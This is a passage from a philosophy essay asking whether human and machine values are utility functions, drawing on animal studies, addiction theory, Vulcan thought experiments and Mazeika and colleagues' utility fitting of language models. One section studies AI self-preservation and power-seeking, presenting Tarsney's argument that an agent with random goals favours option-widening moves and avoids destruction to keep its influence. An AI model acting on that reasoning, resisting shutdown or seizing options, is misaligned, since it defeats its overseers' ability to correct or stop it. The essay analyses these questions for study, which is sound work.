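The same dose is bad for one rat and good for the other under the same drive function. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* likewise lets the utility of salt depend on the animal's physiological state. Brain activity provides some support for such models. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons in a rat's midbrain become less active when the rat tastes salt under normal conditions, but after sodium depletion they respond to salt even more strongly than they did to sugar. Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues found similar reversals in mice for both salt and water.

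The rats' nibbling of a metal lever is harder to explain. The lever isn't salty, and during training the solution had arrived whatever the rats did. An agent that only wanted salt would have had no reason to touch the lever, so an observer who fitted a utility function to the rats' behaviour would have to assign some utility to nibbling metal. Robinson and Berridge also report that, in some earlier experiments, newly salt-deprived rats had to taste salt in their new state before they would repeat actions that had previously produced it. If a rat is drawn to a cue for salt but doesn't do what would get it salt, no single ranking of outcomes guides both kinds of behaviour. But the evidence is mixed, because in another experiment sodium depletion directly increased how often rats pressed a lever associated with salt.

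### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, explains such behaviour by distinguishing "wanting" from "liking". "Wanting", which he also calls incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on an animal. "Liking" is the pleasure of consuming the reward. He uses quotation marks because neither word has quite its everyday meaning. For example, a person can want to pay off a mortgage without feeling any such pull.

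The idea that bodily needs affect both is older. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s Bindra proposed that cues take on some of the motivating power of the rewards they predict, and in the 1980s Toates added that this power depends on the animal's current state. For example, the smell of bread attracts a hungry person more than it does someone who has just eaten.

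In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Terry Robinson (not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment) argue that large, robust brain systems that use dopamine generate "wanting", while smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine generate "liking". Their 1998 review, *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, included a new study of rats whose brains had lost their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine may be what makes rewards attractive, but that it isn't responsible for the pleasure of rewards or for learning about them.

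The salt experiment is weaker evidence that wanting and liking are separate than it might seem. Over 80% of the rats also made "liking" movements at the sight of the salt lever before they had tasted the salt again, so wanting and liking changed together. The experiment shows that an animal can want something it has never liked before, but it doesn't show that an animal can want something without any sign of liking it now. The "liking" movements, such as sticking out the tongue, are also only indirect evidence of felt pleasure.

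Addiction is a clearer case. On Berridge and Robinson's theory, drugs amplify "wanting" excessively, so an addict can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. A utility function fitted to his choices would then reflect how strongly he craves the drug, at least when a dealer or a syringe is in sight, but not how much he enjoys it. In Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin's terms, it would represent decision utility but not experienced utility.

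A fitted utility function doesn't always track "wanting" either. The same addict may check himself into a clinic, following his deliberate plans despite the craving. The function represents whatever determines his choice, and "wanting" is only one of the things that can.

### Four objections from Sotala

The difference between wanting and liking is one of Sotala's four reasons for rejecting utility functions as a definition of human values. He argues that modeling preferences as a black box ignores a person's inner experience. Intuitively, things we both like and want should matter more than things we only want, but a utility function fitted to a person's choices can rank a compulsion they don't enjoy above a pleasure.

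Sotala also objects that utility functions handle inner conflict badly. In a task called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and gets the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to their pointing would imply that they prefer fewer treats, and they would surely disagree. The larger pile seems to attract them regardless of what pointing at it will get them, as the lever did the rats.

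His third objection is that utility functions don't model how values change. *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019), a profile of his work, gives the example of a driver who always takes the longer route to avoid a toll, but wouldn't do so on the way to hospital with a heart attack. The objection is stronger than this example, because a driver who values his life more than the toll has the same ranking on both trips, just as the rat may have the same drive function before and after its injections. A better example is a person who becomes a parent and stops caring about motorcycles, because that person's values have changed in a way that no single ranking explains.

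Finally, we can't work out from a utility function how to extend old values to new situations. Under American law, a landowner once controlled everything above his land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". The aeroplane made this absurd, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld Congress's decision to treat the air as a public highway. Sotala suggests that the change did landowners little harm and made air travel possible, which nobody could have worked out from the preference that ownership should extend upwards forever. But a defender of the utility account can give the same answer as in Miriam's case. If landowners cared about noise, privacy and their crops all along, a utility function over those things would show that a plane at 10,000 metres does them no harm.

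The last two objections mostly concern utility functions over badly described outcomes. The first two are more serious because they hold even if the observer describes every option fully. Sotala says in Creighton's profile, "Utility functions describe behavior rather than the causes of behavior." That is true of a fitted function, but not necessarily of one that the planning controller stores and uses.

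### Emotion as the brain's way of keeping score

Sotala's own definition starts from evolution. Animals can't observe how many descendants an action will leave them, so evolution gave them rewards for things that usually helped, such as food, company and, in young animals, play. A brain that learns from these rewards needs to recognise when different-looking situations lead to similar outcomes. Sotala points to a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It came to represent screens with similar prospects in similar ways, even when they looked different.

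He suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations that previously rewarded us. The brain records how promising a concept is through affect, so the thought of friendship feels good and the thought of betrayal feels bad. Affect also spreads as a learned cost-to-go function would. Someone who is afraid of snakes may start by avoiding zoos, then become anxious about any occasion when somebody might suggest going to one.

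This proposal partly answers the objection that a cost-to-go function confuses means with ends. Sotala allows that a concept can remain attractive after it has lost its connection with the original reward. For example, a man who first enjoyed gardening for his grandmother's praise may still love it long after her death. Gardening is then one of his intrinsic values, whereas it was only a means if he gives it up as soon as the praise stops.

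Sotala cites the experiment by Tindell and colleagues as evidence that affect depends on context, as his definition requires. But the experiment is also a problem for the definition, because the rats had never received a reward from intense salt. The cue for the salt therefore couldn't have become attractive by reminding them of past rewards from it. Sotala would need to add that the brain can also estimate rewards it has never received, at least for needs that evolution has prepared it for.

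Both sides in the dispute over the special-case claim can use Sotala's theory. If emotion is how the human brain stores an estimate of future reward, then a machine could store the same estimate as a number, and feelings would be a detail of the human implementation, as the special-case claim holds. But Sotala based values on "liking" rather than "wanting" because the things we like seem to be the ones truly important to us. He admits that this is a preliminary conjecture based on intuition. An opponent of the special-case claim can reply that the intuition is right, and that we have it because of how liking feels. If only the role in guiding behaviour mattered, "wanting" would be at least as good a candidate, since it influences what people do more directly.

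### Learned estimates, emotions and many small judges

*Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post about AI alignment, proposes that human values are nearly the same thing as values in reinforcement learning, which are learned estimates of future reward, discounted for delay. On this view, a critic in the brain learns to make these estimates, and when someone says that she values freedom, her concept of freedom triggers the same kind of dopamine signal as a light that has regularly come before food. The best evidence comes from simple animal experiments, in which a cue that predicts food half the time produces about half the dopamine response. The post acknowledges that applying this to freedom is an extrapolation.

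A commenter objected that heroin would greatly excite his reward system, yet it would be wrong to say that he prefers it. He argued that he has learned to avoid heroin, and that this knowledge is stored in the actor, which chooses actions, rather than in the critic. The post's author replied that the critic also evaluates imagined consequences. When someone pictures years of stealing to pay for the next dose, the critic gives that future a very bad score, so the person stays away.

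This reply explains the behaviour of a prudent person who has never tried heroin, but it is less convincing for an addict who vividly pictures the same consequences and takes the drug anyway. The post also describes a complication for any utility account. Four food pellets produce a strong dopamine response in an animal that has never had more than four, but a much weaker response in one that has recently had ten. The post infers that people don't maximise any single quantity, because the number attached to a reward depends on what came before.

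Some writers on AI and neuroscience give reward a much smaller role. One view is that human values are mainly concepts people acquire through language and culture, only loosely connected to drives such as hunger. On this view, people with enough food and shelter get little guidance from basic rewards, so they pursue whatever their culture has taught them to admire. The view also denies that human values are utility functions, because people often don't know what they want from life, contradict themselves, and change their values after a conversation. The special-case claim lets the content of human values come from anywhere, including culture, but the contradictions are a problem for it because a utility function can't contain them.

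Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look for the foundation in older parts of the brain. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of culture. For the mammalian values, they adopt a list of seven emotional systems from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. A child who cries when his mother leaves and a puppy that whines when its owner goes out express the same system.

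Sarma and Hay hope that apparent conflicts of values will often turn out to be conflicts between positions. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and the other wants Italian food because she likes noodles, they can go to a Thai restaurant. This works well when a third option satisfies everyone. But when a deer has to either defend its fawn or flee, fear and care are in real conflict. A utility function would have to specify how much of one is worth how much of the other, and a list of emotional systems doesn't include that information.

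In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that evolution produced such a common scale. Because living things have to keep themselves alive, evolution has equipped them with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a dangerous action before it can kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Pain, thirst, curiosity and social norms also select among actions, each for its own purpose and on its own time scale. According to Heylighen, nothing adds up their outputs, and in people they compete in something like a discussion.

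This description of the brain is plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Heylighen draws. A thirsty, frightened animal at a water hole has to drink or run, so its selectors produce some decision even if nothing computes a total. If its decisions are consistent enough, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that a utility function can still describe them. Heylighen's argument counts against the realist reading, on which utilities are something inside the animal that explains its behavior. It doesn't settle whether a utility function can summarize the animal's choices, and the rats that nibbled the lever but didn't work for salt suggest that sometimes none can.

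### Wanting not to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a sharper inner conflict in his 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. An unwilling addict craves a drug and also wants to refrain from taking it. He hates his addiction, fights it, and wants to act on his desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels defeated by his craving. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, also takes the drug and may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on.

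Frankfurt calls the unwilling addict's wish a second-order volition, a desire that a particular desire should lead to action. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, without wanting to take it.

In 1975 Gary Watson asked why a second-order desire should have this authority. It is just another desire, and a person could have a third-order desire to be rid of it. Watson proposed distinguishing values from desires by their source. A person's values are what he judges, in a calm and honest moment, to be worth pursuing in his life, and his desires are whatever moves him to act. A squash player who has just lost may have a strong urge to hit his opponent with the racket but see nothing good in doing it. On this account the addict values refraining, however strong his craving is.

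In 1989, David Lewis defined valuing something as desiring to desire it. An addict may desire his high but wish that he didn't, in which case he doesn't value it. Unlike Watson's theory, this definition doesn't require valuing to be a judgement about what is good. But it has to exclude Frankfurt's doctor, who desires to desire a drug that he doesn't value. It could do so by requiring that a person want the desire for its own sake, since the doctor wants it for its usefulness.

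Watson's and Lewis's theories both challenge the special-case claim. A salt-starved rat desires salt, but it presumably has no desires about its desires and makes no judgements about how to live. On either theory, the rat therefore values nothing, and human values differ from rats' motives in structure, not just in content. A defender of the claim can answer that wanting to be free of a craving is just another preference, about an unusual subject.

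Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) comes closer to the neuroscience. Desires usually move us to act and give us pleasure when we satisfy them, but Schroeder treats both as typical effects of desire. On his theory, to desire something is for the brain to treat the thought of it as a reward and use it as a signal for learning. Drugs can set off this signal chemically, without any thought of something the person desires. An addict's motivation to take a drug could then be much stronger than his desire for it, and we would overestimate that desire if we judged it by his behaviour.

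Schroeder identifies the learning signal with the release of dopamine, but Berridge and Robinson deny that dopamine's main function is learning. If they are right, dopamine activity measures how strongly a reward attracts a person, and can't by itself show how much the person desires that reward in Schroeder's sense.

### Can one function hold a conflict?

A utility function can score a person's cravings as well as his actions. Suppose a doctor can offer a pill that permanently ends the craving, and three addicts rank the possible outcomes as follows.

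| Addict | Craves and takes the drug | Craves and refrains | Has no craving and refrains | Choice while the craving lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 2 | 0 | 1 | takes it |
| Would like a cure | 2 | 0 | 10 | takes it |
| Unwilling | 2 | 5 | 10 | should refrain |

The first two both take the drug, but the second would swallow the pill and the first wouldn't. A rich enough utility function can therefore represent a preference about one's own desires, and choices can reveal that preference. This supports the utility account and answers part of Sotala's objection.

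But the second addict is like someone with an itch, who would prefer not to itch but has no objection to scratching. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, by contrast, thinks he should refrain even while the craving lasts, so refraining has to score higher than taking the drug. The function then predicts that he will refrain, but he takes the drug. If we lower the score for refraining until the prediction is right, we turn him into the second addict. So no function he maximises at that moment can represent that he took the drug against his own judgement.

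Economists often explain such behaviour by preferences that change over time. Suppose the drug gives the addict 6 units of pleasure tonight but causes 10 units of misery tomorrow, and he gives future pleasure and misery half weight. In the morning the drug is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to him, so he hides his money. In the evening it is worth 6 − 5 = +1, so he goes looking for it. This explains why people make plans and break them, but it doesn't fully explain Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because he still wants to refrain as he takes the drug.

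The alternative is to give him two functions. Let one represent his considered judgement, as in Watson's theory, and the other the pull of his desires, and suppose that the higher total decides what he does. A contented addict can have exactly the same totals:

| | Judgement | Pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict takes the drug | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Unwilling addict refrains | 5 | 0 | 5 |
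| Contented addict takes the drug | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Contented addict refrains | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The separate columns represent the conflict, which is lost in the totals because they show only which side won. Sotala concedes that his own framework is also incomplete here. He can describe the wish to quit as bad feelings attached to the idea of being a drug user, but he can't fully explain why people act against such wishes. He suggests adding separate mental modules for short-term and long-term rewards, and according to Creighton he has since worked on modelling a person as a system of several agents.

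The utility account identifies an agent's values with the function he maximises, so having two functions is a problem for that account, though not for the use of mathematics in the theory of values. If the addict maximises anything, it is the total, but he would say that his values are in the first column. A defender of the account could define the addict's values as the function he would maximise if his judgement were in control. The defender would then have to explain why the addict's values are found in his judgement and not in his craving, and neither column contains that explanation.

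Watson has an answer, but it relies on calm and honest moments that may be hard to identify. An addict may say he wants to quit only because his family expects to hear it. Paying for the pill himself, on a day when he felt no craving and nobody was watching, would be better evidence. Even this isn't conclusive, because a man might also secretly pay to get rid of a desire he is merely ashamed of, such as an attraction to men if his town condemns it. His judgement, formed by that town, may be mistaken about what he cares about.

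## Minds without feeling

The unwilling addict and the salt-starved rat very probably both have feelings, so neither can show whether an agent needs feelings to value anything. To find out, we need agents with clear aims whose feelings are missing or badly damaged.

### A machine that makes paperclips

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI system whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The system would earn money only to buy steel, for example, and study chemistry only to make better wire. Nothing in this description implies that the system is conscious.

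In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses such machines to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant planner could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

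If Hume was right that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, a highly intelligent machine could recognize that paperclips aren't worth making and still make them. Bostrom adds that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because a strong enough desire could outweigh that belief, or the machine could plan very well without ever forming it. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday and would choose agony on that day over a slight ache on any other. This man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning for what he wants, for example by scheduling painful operations for Tuesdays.

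The thesis needs a sense of "goal" that doesn't involve human feelings. If having paperclips as a goal meant longing for them, a machine that felt nothing would have no final goals, however intelligent it was. Bostrom avoids saying that machines have "drives" because the word suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most do it.

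This doesn't show that "value" has the same thin sense. Someone who thinks valuing requires feeling can say the machine has goals but no values, and still worry about what it will do to achieve those goals.

### Goals drawn at random

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines this thin sense of "goal" exactly, without reference to experience. It represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each of a finite number of outcomes. The agent faces decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events that end in those outcomes. In every tree, it follows a strategy with the highest expected utility.

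Tarsney wants to know what such an agent will probably do when nobody knows its goals, so he draws its utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, give every region of possible functions some chance of selection, and give zero probability to functions that assign the same number to every outcome. He explains that a system with such a function has in effect no final goals and doesn't seem to be a genuine agent.

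A small example shows why he needs this exclusion. A workshop will produce one batch of paperclips, staples or pins, each with a probability of one third. An agent can leave things as they are or move to a better-equipped workshop, where it can shift up to 0.1 of the probability from any one product to any other.

| Utility of paperclips, staples and pins | Expected utility in the old workshop | Best expected utility in the new one |
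|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tarsney proves that when a move widens an agent's possibilities in every direction, as this one does, an agent with randomly drawn goals will choose it with probability 1. The proof starts with the best lottery available without the move and shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent in the last row has no better outcome to shift probability to, so the theorem doesn't hold for it.

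The same approach explains why a paperclip maximiser might avoid destruction without fearing it. Once destroyed, it can no longer influence anything. In an idealised case, it could get the same result by surviving and doing nothing, so survival removes no options and usually adds some. Tarsney also shows that such results are limited, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and then an agent's likely choice may depend on its goals.

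Even if constant utility functions are excluded, a stone can be described as maximising a function that ranks its staying put highest. Tarsney's definition rules out stones because it requires an agent to maximise its function in every decision tree, and a stone can't choose a branch. A machine could also fail to meet the definition. Tarsney calls expected utility maximisation a substantive assumption and is sceptical of a well-known argument that any sufficiently optimised agent will satisfy it.

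### A future with nothing of value

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* relies on the distinction between what an agent pursues and what is worth pursuing. He argues that a future shaped by goals not inherited in detail from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. A paperclip maximiser has a utility function and takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect it to discover that its function is wrong and rewrite it.

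Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out a single human value could ruin the future. A mind that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience forever. Another might seek the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the third is possible. In his examples, feelings affect how good the future is, but a mind can have a goal without them.

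An obvious objection is that this view is parochial, since a galaxy of creatures quite unlike us might take great interest in their own pursuits. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome such a galaxy, and that welcoming it is a human value that a paperclip maximiser doesn't share. This reply works against someone who would be content with any future, but it doesn't establish that most departures from human values would lead to a future as bad as one full of paperclips. He says a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier posts.

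What an agent pursues is distinct from what is worth pursuing, whether or not that forecast is right. Someone who thinks paperclips are as worthwhile as poems is claiming more than that the machine pursues paperclips. So a worthless future is no more of an objection to the utility account than the torturer who consistently maximises suffering.

### Chalmers's Vulcans

A paperclip maximiser may have no experiences, so it can't show whether the problem is a lack of consciousness or a lack of pleasure and pain. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers separates the two by imagining "philosophical Vulcans", who consciously see, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He knows of no human like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, can't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences.

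A Vulcan wouldn't eat a good meal for enjoyment, but she might devote her life to physics or to helping her neighbours because she judges these things important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill her to save an hour's drive. To support this intuition, he considers people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is hard to see why the small step from faint feelings to none should make an enormous difference. If they matter less, then unemotional people in general matter less, which he also finds monstrous.

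These thought experiments concern whether a Vulcan matters, which is a different question from whether anything matters to her. Smithies points out in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status* that destroying a rainforest for convenience would also be monstrous, although nothing is good or bad for a rainforest in the way it is for a person. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if her death affected nobody else. But the blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) suggests that her life might contain nothing basically good or bad for her, and that this lack might itself be bad for her compared with the life she could have. We would then have strong reasons to give her the capacity for feeling, even if success in physics were not good for her now.

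Chalmers's argument that Vulcans have desires bears more directly on values. A Vulcan physicist has a broad goal and smaller projects that serve it, believes they are worth pursuing, and acts when she thinks her actions will help, which is how desires normally work. He adds that people do many mundane things that bring them no pleasure, and that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking. Even if someone insists that caring must involve affect by definition, he says, a Vulcan's attitude to physics still seems to be "a sort of valuing".

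The neuroscience gives him only modest support. An animal that wants something without liking it still has a brain capable of both, so it doesn't show that a creature with no capacity for affect could want anything. Smithies also counts the felt attraction of a desire as affect, even when it isn't pleasant, as in hunger or unrequited love. In his view, a true Vulcan isn't drawn to physics at all, and anyone who pictures her absorbed in a problem is probably imagining her with some affect.

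### The man who turns on radios

Smithies takes his main example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want music or news, he gets no pleasure from the radios, and their silence doesn't bother him. But he isn't acting by reflex, since he presses a button only if he believes it will turn on a radio, and he won't press it if he thinks it will set off a bomb.

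Smithies argues that the man has no desire to turn on radios. Wanting something for its own sake gives a person at least some reason to pursue it, even if better reasons outweigh it. The man has no such reason, since turning on radios seems utterly pointless even to him. According to Smithies, the man lacks any disposition to feel attracted to turning on radios. Someone who just feels like doing a handstand does have a reason to do one, even if they don't believe that handstands are valuable.

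A utility function that counts how many radios are playing and gives explosions a very low score would fit this man's behaviour well. If he were a brilliant planner and pursued paperclips instead of radios, he would be a paperclip maximiser, and better planning wouldn't make the activity any less pointless. So if Smithies is right and valuing something requires having a reason to pursue it, the maximiser doesn't value paperclips.

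Chalmers is inclined to say that the man does want to turn on radios and has some reason to do so, though not an especially good one. He also denies that Vulcans resemble the man, because Vulcans judge their ends to be important. Smithies answers that this judgement can justify an action only if it is itself justified, and that it then merely passes on justification from something else. Chalmers points out that the same argument would threaten mathematical beliefs. The chain of reasons for those beliefs might end in intuitions, in beliefs that need no further support, or in beliefs that support one another, and he sees no reason why value judgements couldn't be justified in the same ways.

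Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange. The radio example makes it plausible that someone can be disposed to bring something about without valuing it, but we can make sense of the man's behaviour in more than one way. He might feel drawn to playing radios, or he might have come to believe, after long reflection, that a silent radio is a small injustice. In the second case he is eccentric, but his behaviour has a point from his own perspective.

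Smithies gives a good example for the opposing view in Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he ought to turn him in. Huck's judgement is a poor guide to what he cares about. This counts against Watson's proposal that a person's values are what he judges worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that a creature without affect couldn't care about anything.

In *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, Mogensen also treats affect as necessary for desire. A reader objected that this leaves out much of what people recognise as their desires, including goals, judgements about how satisfactory their lives are, and emotionally detached moral judgements. Luke Roelofs defends a position between those of Smithies and Chalmers, on which a being matters morally if it has conscious states that motivate it by presenting reasons to act. Feelings can do this, and perhaps evaluative beliefs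 can too. If so, Vulcans could matter morally, but a paperclip maximiser without conscious experience still would not.

Chalmers considers Roelofs's condition much more tenable than requiring affect, but still too narrow. He imagines pure thinkers who contemplate mathematics without any motivation to act, and he thinks that killing one would be a very serious wrong. He may be right that the condition is too narrow as a test for moral status, but that doesn't count against using it as a test for valuing, because a being could matter a great deal morally and still value nothing.

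Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is required. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler argues that an entity could act and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. In *Agential value*, Delon argues that sentience isn't necessary for valence, the positive or negative character of a state. Chalmers accepts for the sake of argument that an unconscious duplicate of a human being could have desires without affect, but he suspects that those desires would matter less, because things are meaningful only to a conscious being.

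### Elliot and the four decks

Some people have lost part of their emotional lives. In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a man he calls Elliot. Surgeons removed a tumour from behind Elliot's forehead, along with damaged tissue from his frontal lobes. His memory, language and intelligence remained normal or better, but at work he could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad business venture and went bankrupt.

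In the laboratory, Elliot could think of many ways to handle an awkward social situation and foresee their consequences. After one session, he said he still wouldn't know what to do. He also told Damasio that subjects that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did. Damasio suggested that Elliot's cold-blooded reasoning kept him from giving different options different values, which made his decision-making landscape "hopelessly flat".

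Taken literally, this would give Elliot the constant utility function that Tarsney excludes. But an agent that rated all outcomes alike would have no reason to spend an afternoon comparing filing systems. Patients with similar injuries also show clear preferences in the gambling task that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published in 1994. Players receive $2,000 in play money and try to win as much as they can by drawing cards from four decks. The game ends after 100 cards, which players don't know in advance.

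| Deck | Gain from each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Most healthy players tried all four decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region affected in Elliot, kept preferring A and B. In 1997 the same group measured tiny changes in how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat more when about to draw from A or B, and started avoiding those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients never developed this response. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but still drew from them.

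Damasio explains these results with the somatic marker hypothesis. When someone considers an option, her brain partly recreates the bodily state that followed similar choices in the past, such as a tightening in the stomach. This state marks the option as promising or dangerous before she has calculated anything. The brain can also simulate the bodily state without producing it.

In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the evidence by asking players detailed questions about each deck, where earlier experimenters had asked broad ones, such as what they knew about the game. Players identified the better decks more reliably in their answers than in their choices. When they chose well, their conscious knowledge of the gains and losses was nearly always enough to explain the choice. On this evidence, their success can be explained without unconscious bodily signals.

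Another possible explanation for the patients' failure is that they had trouble giving up an early preference. Decks A and B look best at first because their heavy losses come later. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues maintained that conscious knowledge doesn't rule out bodily markers, and pointed to the patients who understood the game and still chose badly. But trouble giving up an old preference could also produce that behaviour. The task is therefore weak evidence that emotion guides good choices, and Elliot's injury may have harmed more than his emotions.

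Even if Damasio is right about people, it would follow only that humans need emotion to decide well, not that every agent does. A short program could draw ten cards from each deck and break even, then compare the averages and take the remaining sixty cards from C and D. It would finish $1,500 ahead without any bodily reactions.

A programmer would have to tell a program that dollars count, but the experimenters told the patients that too. Any agent needs something to make one result count for more than another, and an agent with limited time also needs something to make it stop deliberating. In people, emotion may do both. Damasio's theory doesn't require the emotion to be felt. He distinguishes an emotion, which is a set of changes in the body and brain, from the feeling of it, and he allows that markers can work unconsciously.

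### Emotional vulnerability and judgements of worth

Some philosophers connect valuing with emotion regardless of what emotion contributes to decisions. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that to value something is to have a complex of attitudes towards it, involving perception, emotion and deliberation as well as desire and conduct. She distinguishes ways of valuing, such as love, respect, admiration and use, which differ in kind and not only in strength. A father loves his daughter, for example, but uses his coat. Anderson also denies that valuing starts with outcomes. The father wants his daughter's operation to succeed because he values her, and a utility function over outcomes represents only that desire.

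Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* divides the attitude of valuing into several parts. Someone who values a friendship believes that it is worth valuing. She is vulnerable to emotions about it, such as feeling anxious when her friend is ill or feeling hurt if her friend betrays her, and she regards these emotions as fitting. She also sees the friendship as a source of reasons to act, for instance to cancel her plans and visit her friend in the hospital. This analysis explains how a person can think birdwatching is valuable without valuing it herself. She has the belief, but she wouldn't be disappointed if a morning of birdwatching were ruined.

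A Vulcan physicist can believe that physics is worthwhile and treat it as a source of reasons, but she lacks the emotions. A paperclip maximiser can pursue paperclips without believing they are worth pursuing, so it has at most something like the reasons. The analysis doesn't require human emotions, so an alien could satisfy it. Yet it seems to exclude a dog that pines for its owner, because the dog presumably doesn't believe that its owner is worth valuing.

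Defenders of the special-case claim can reply that Anderson and Scheffler have described human valuing, not valuing in general. Anxiety keeps a sick friend on our minds when other things compete for attention, and a machine could do the same by raising a number in its list of priorities. This reply works for emotions that help a person protect what she values, but it is harder to apply to grief. A woman whose friend has died can't bring him back, and her grief may make her worse at everything else. Still, if she had been incapable of grief, we would doubt that she had valued him as a friend. When a paperclip maximiser permanently loses a factory, it revises its plans and has nothing left to do about the loss.

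The reply can still hold in this example, since the machine ranks the world in which the factory survived above the actual one. But if valuing requires only that ranking, then in people grief usually accompanies valuing a friend but isn't part of it. Neither side can prove the other wrong just by describing the two cases again.

### What would make the dispute more than verbal?

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers proposes a test for such stalemates. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. Without the word "value", they can agree that the maximiser ranks outcomes, plans accordingly and doesn't grieve. If no other disagreement remains, they can call its ranking "values" or reserve the word for creatures that grieve, whichever is more convenient.

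People could still disagree about behaviour. Someone might predict that an agent that lacks both affect and any mechanism that does the same job will fail as Elliot did when it has to organise a whole life rather than play a card game. Builders of machines could test this. If an agent needs only a mechanism that does the job of affect, with or without feeling, that would support the special-case claim, because feeling would be one way of building the mechanism. If no unfeeling mechanism could do the job, that would seriously undermine the claim.

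The other disagreement is about what we owe to such agents. Suppose someone can erase a Vulcan's lifetime of work in physics, or close a paperclip maximiser's last factory, without affecting anybody else. Chalmers thinks the Vulcan has something at stake. Smithies thinks nothing is good or bad for her, so erasing her work can't harm her. They would still disagree if neither used the word "value". We can use the maximiser's utility function to predict that it will try to keep the factory open, but not to determine whether closing the factory would wrong the machine.

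## Language models choosing between outcomes

Someone who imagines a paperclip maximiser chooses its goal, but nobody chose how a language model should rank outcomes such as a pet parrot, a carbon tax and an asteroid strike. Companies train language models to predict text and then to answer as helpful assistants. If a model nevertheless ranks such outcomes consistently, the utility account suggests that it has values of its own and that researchers can find them by fitting a utility function.

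In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the most direct attempt to define language models' values as utility functions. They concluded that "value systems" have already emerged in these models, but later experiments have cast doubt on that conclusion.

### From forced choices to numbers

Mazeika and colleagues wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the answer. They repeated each question in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't look like a preference for one outcome. Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the comparisons likely to be most informative.

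A model often gives different answers to the same question. To allow for this, Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. The curve for outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

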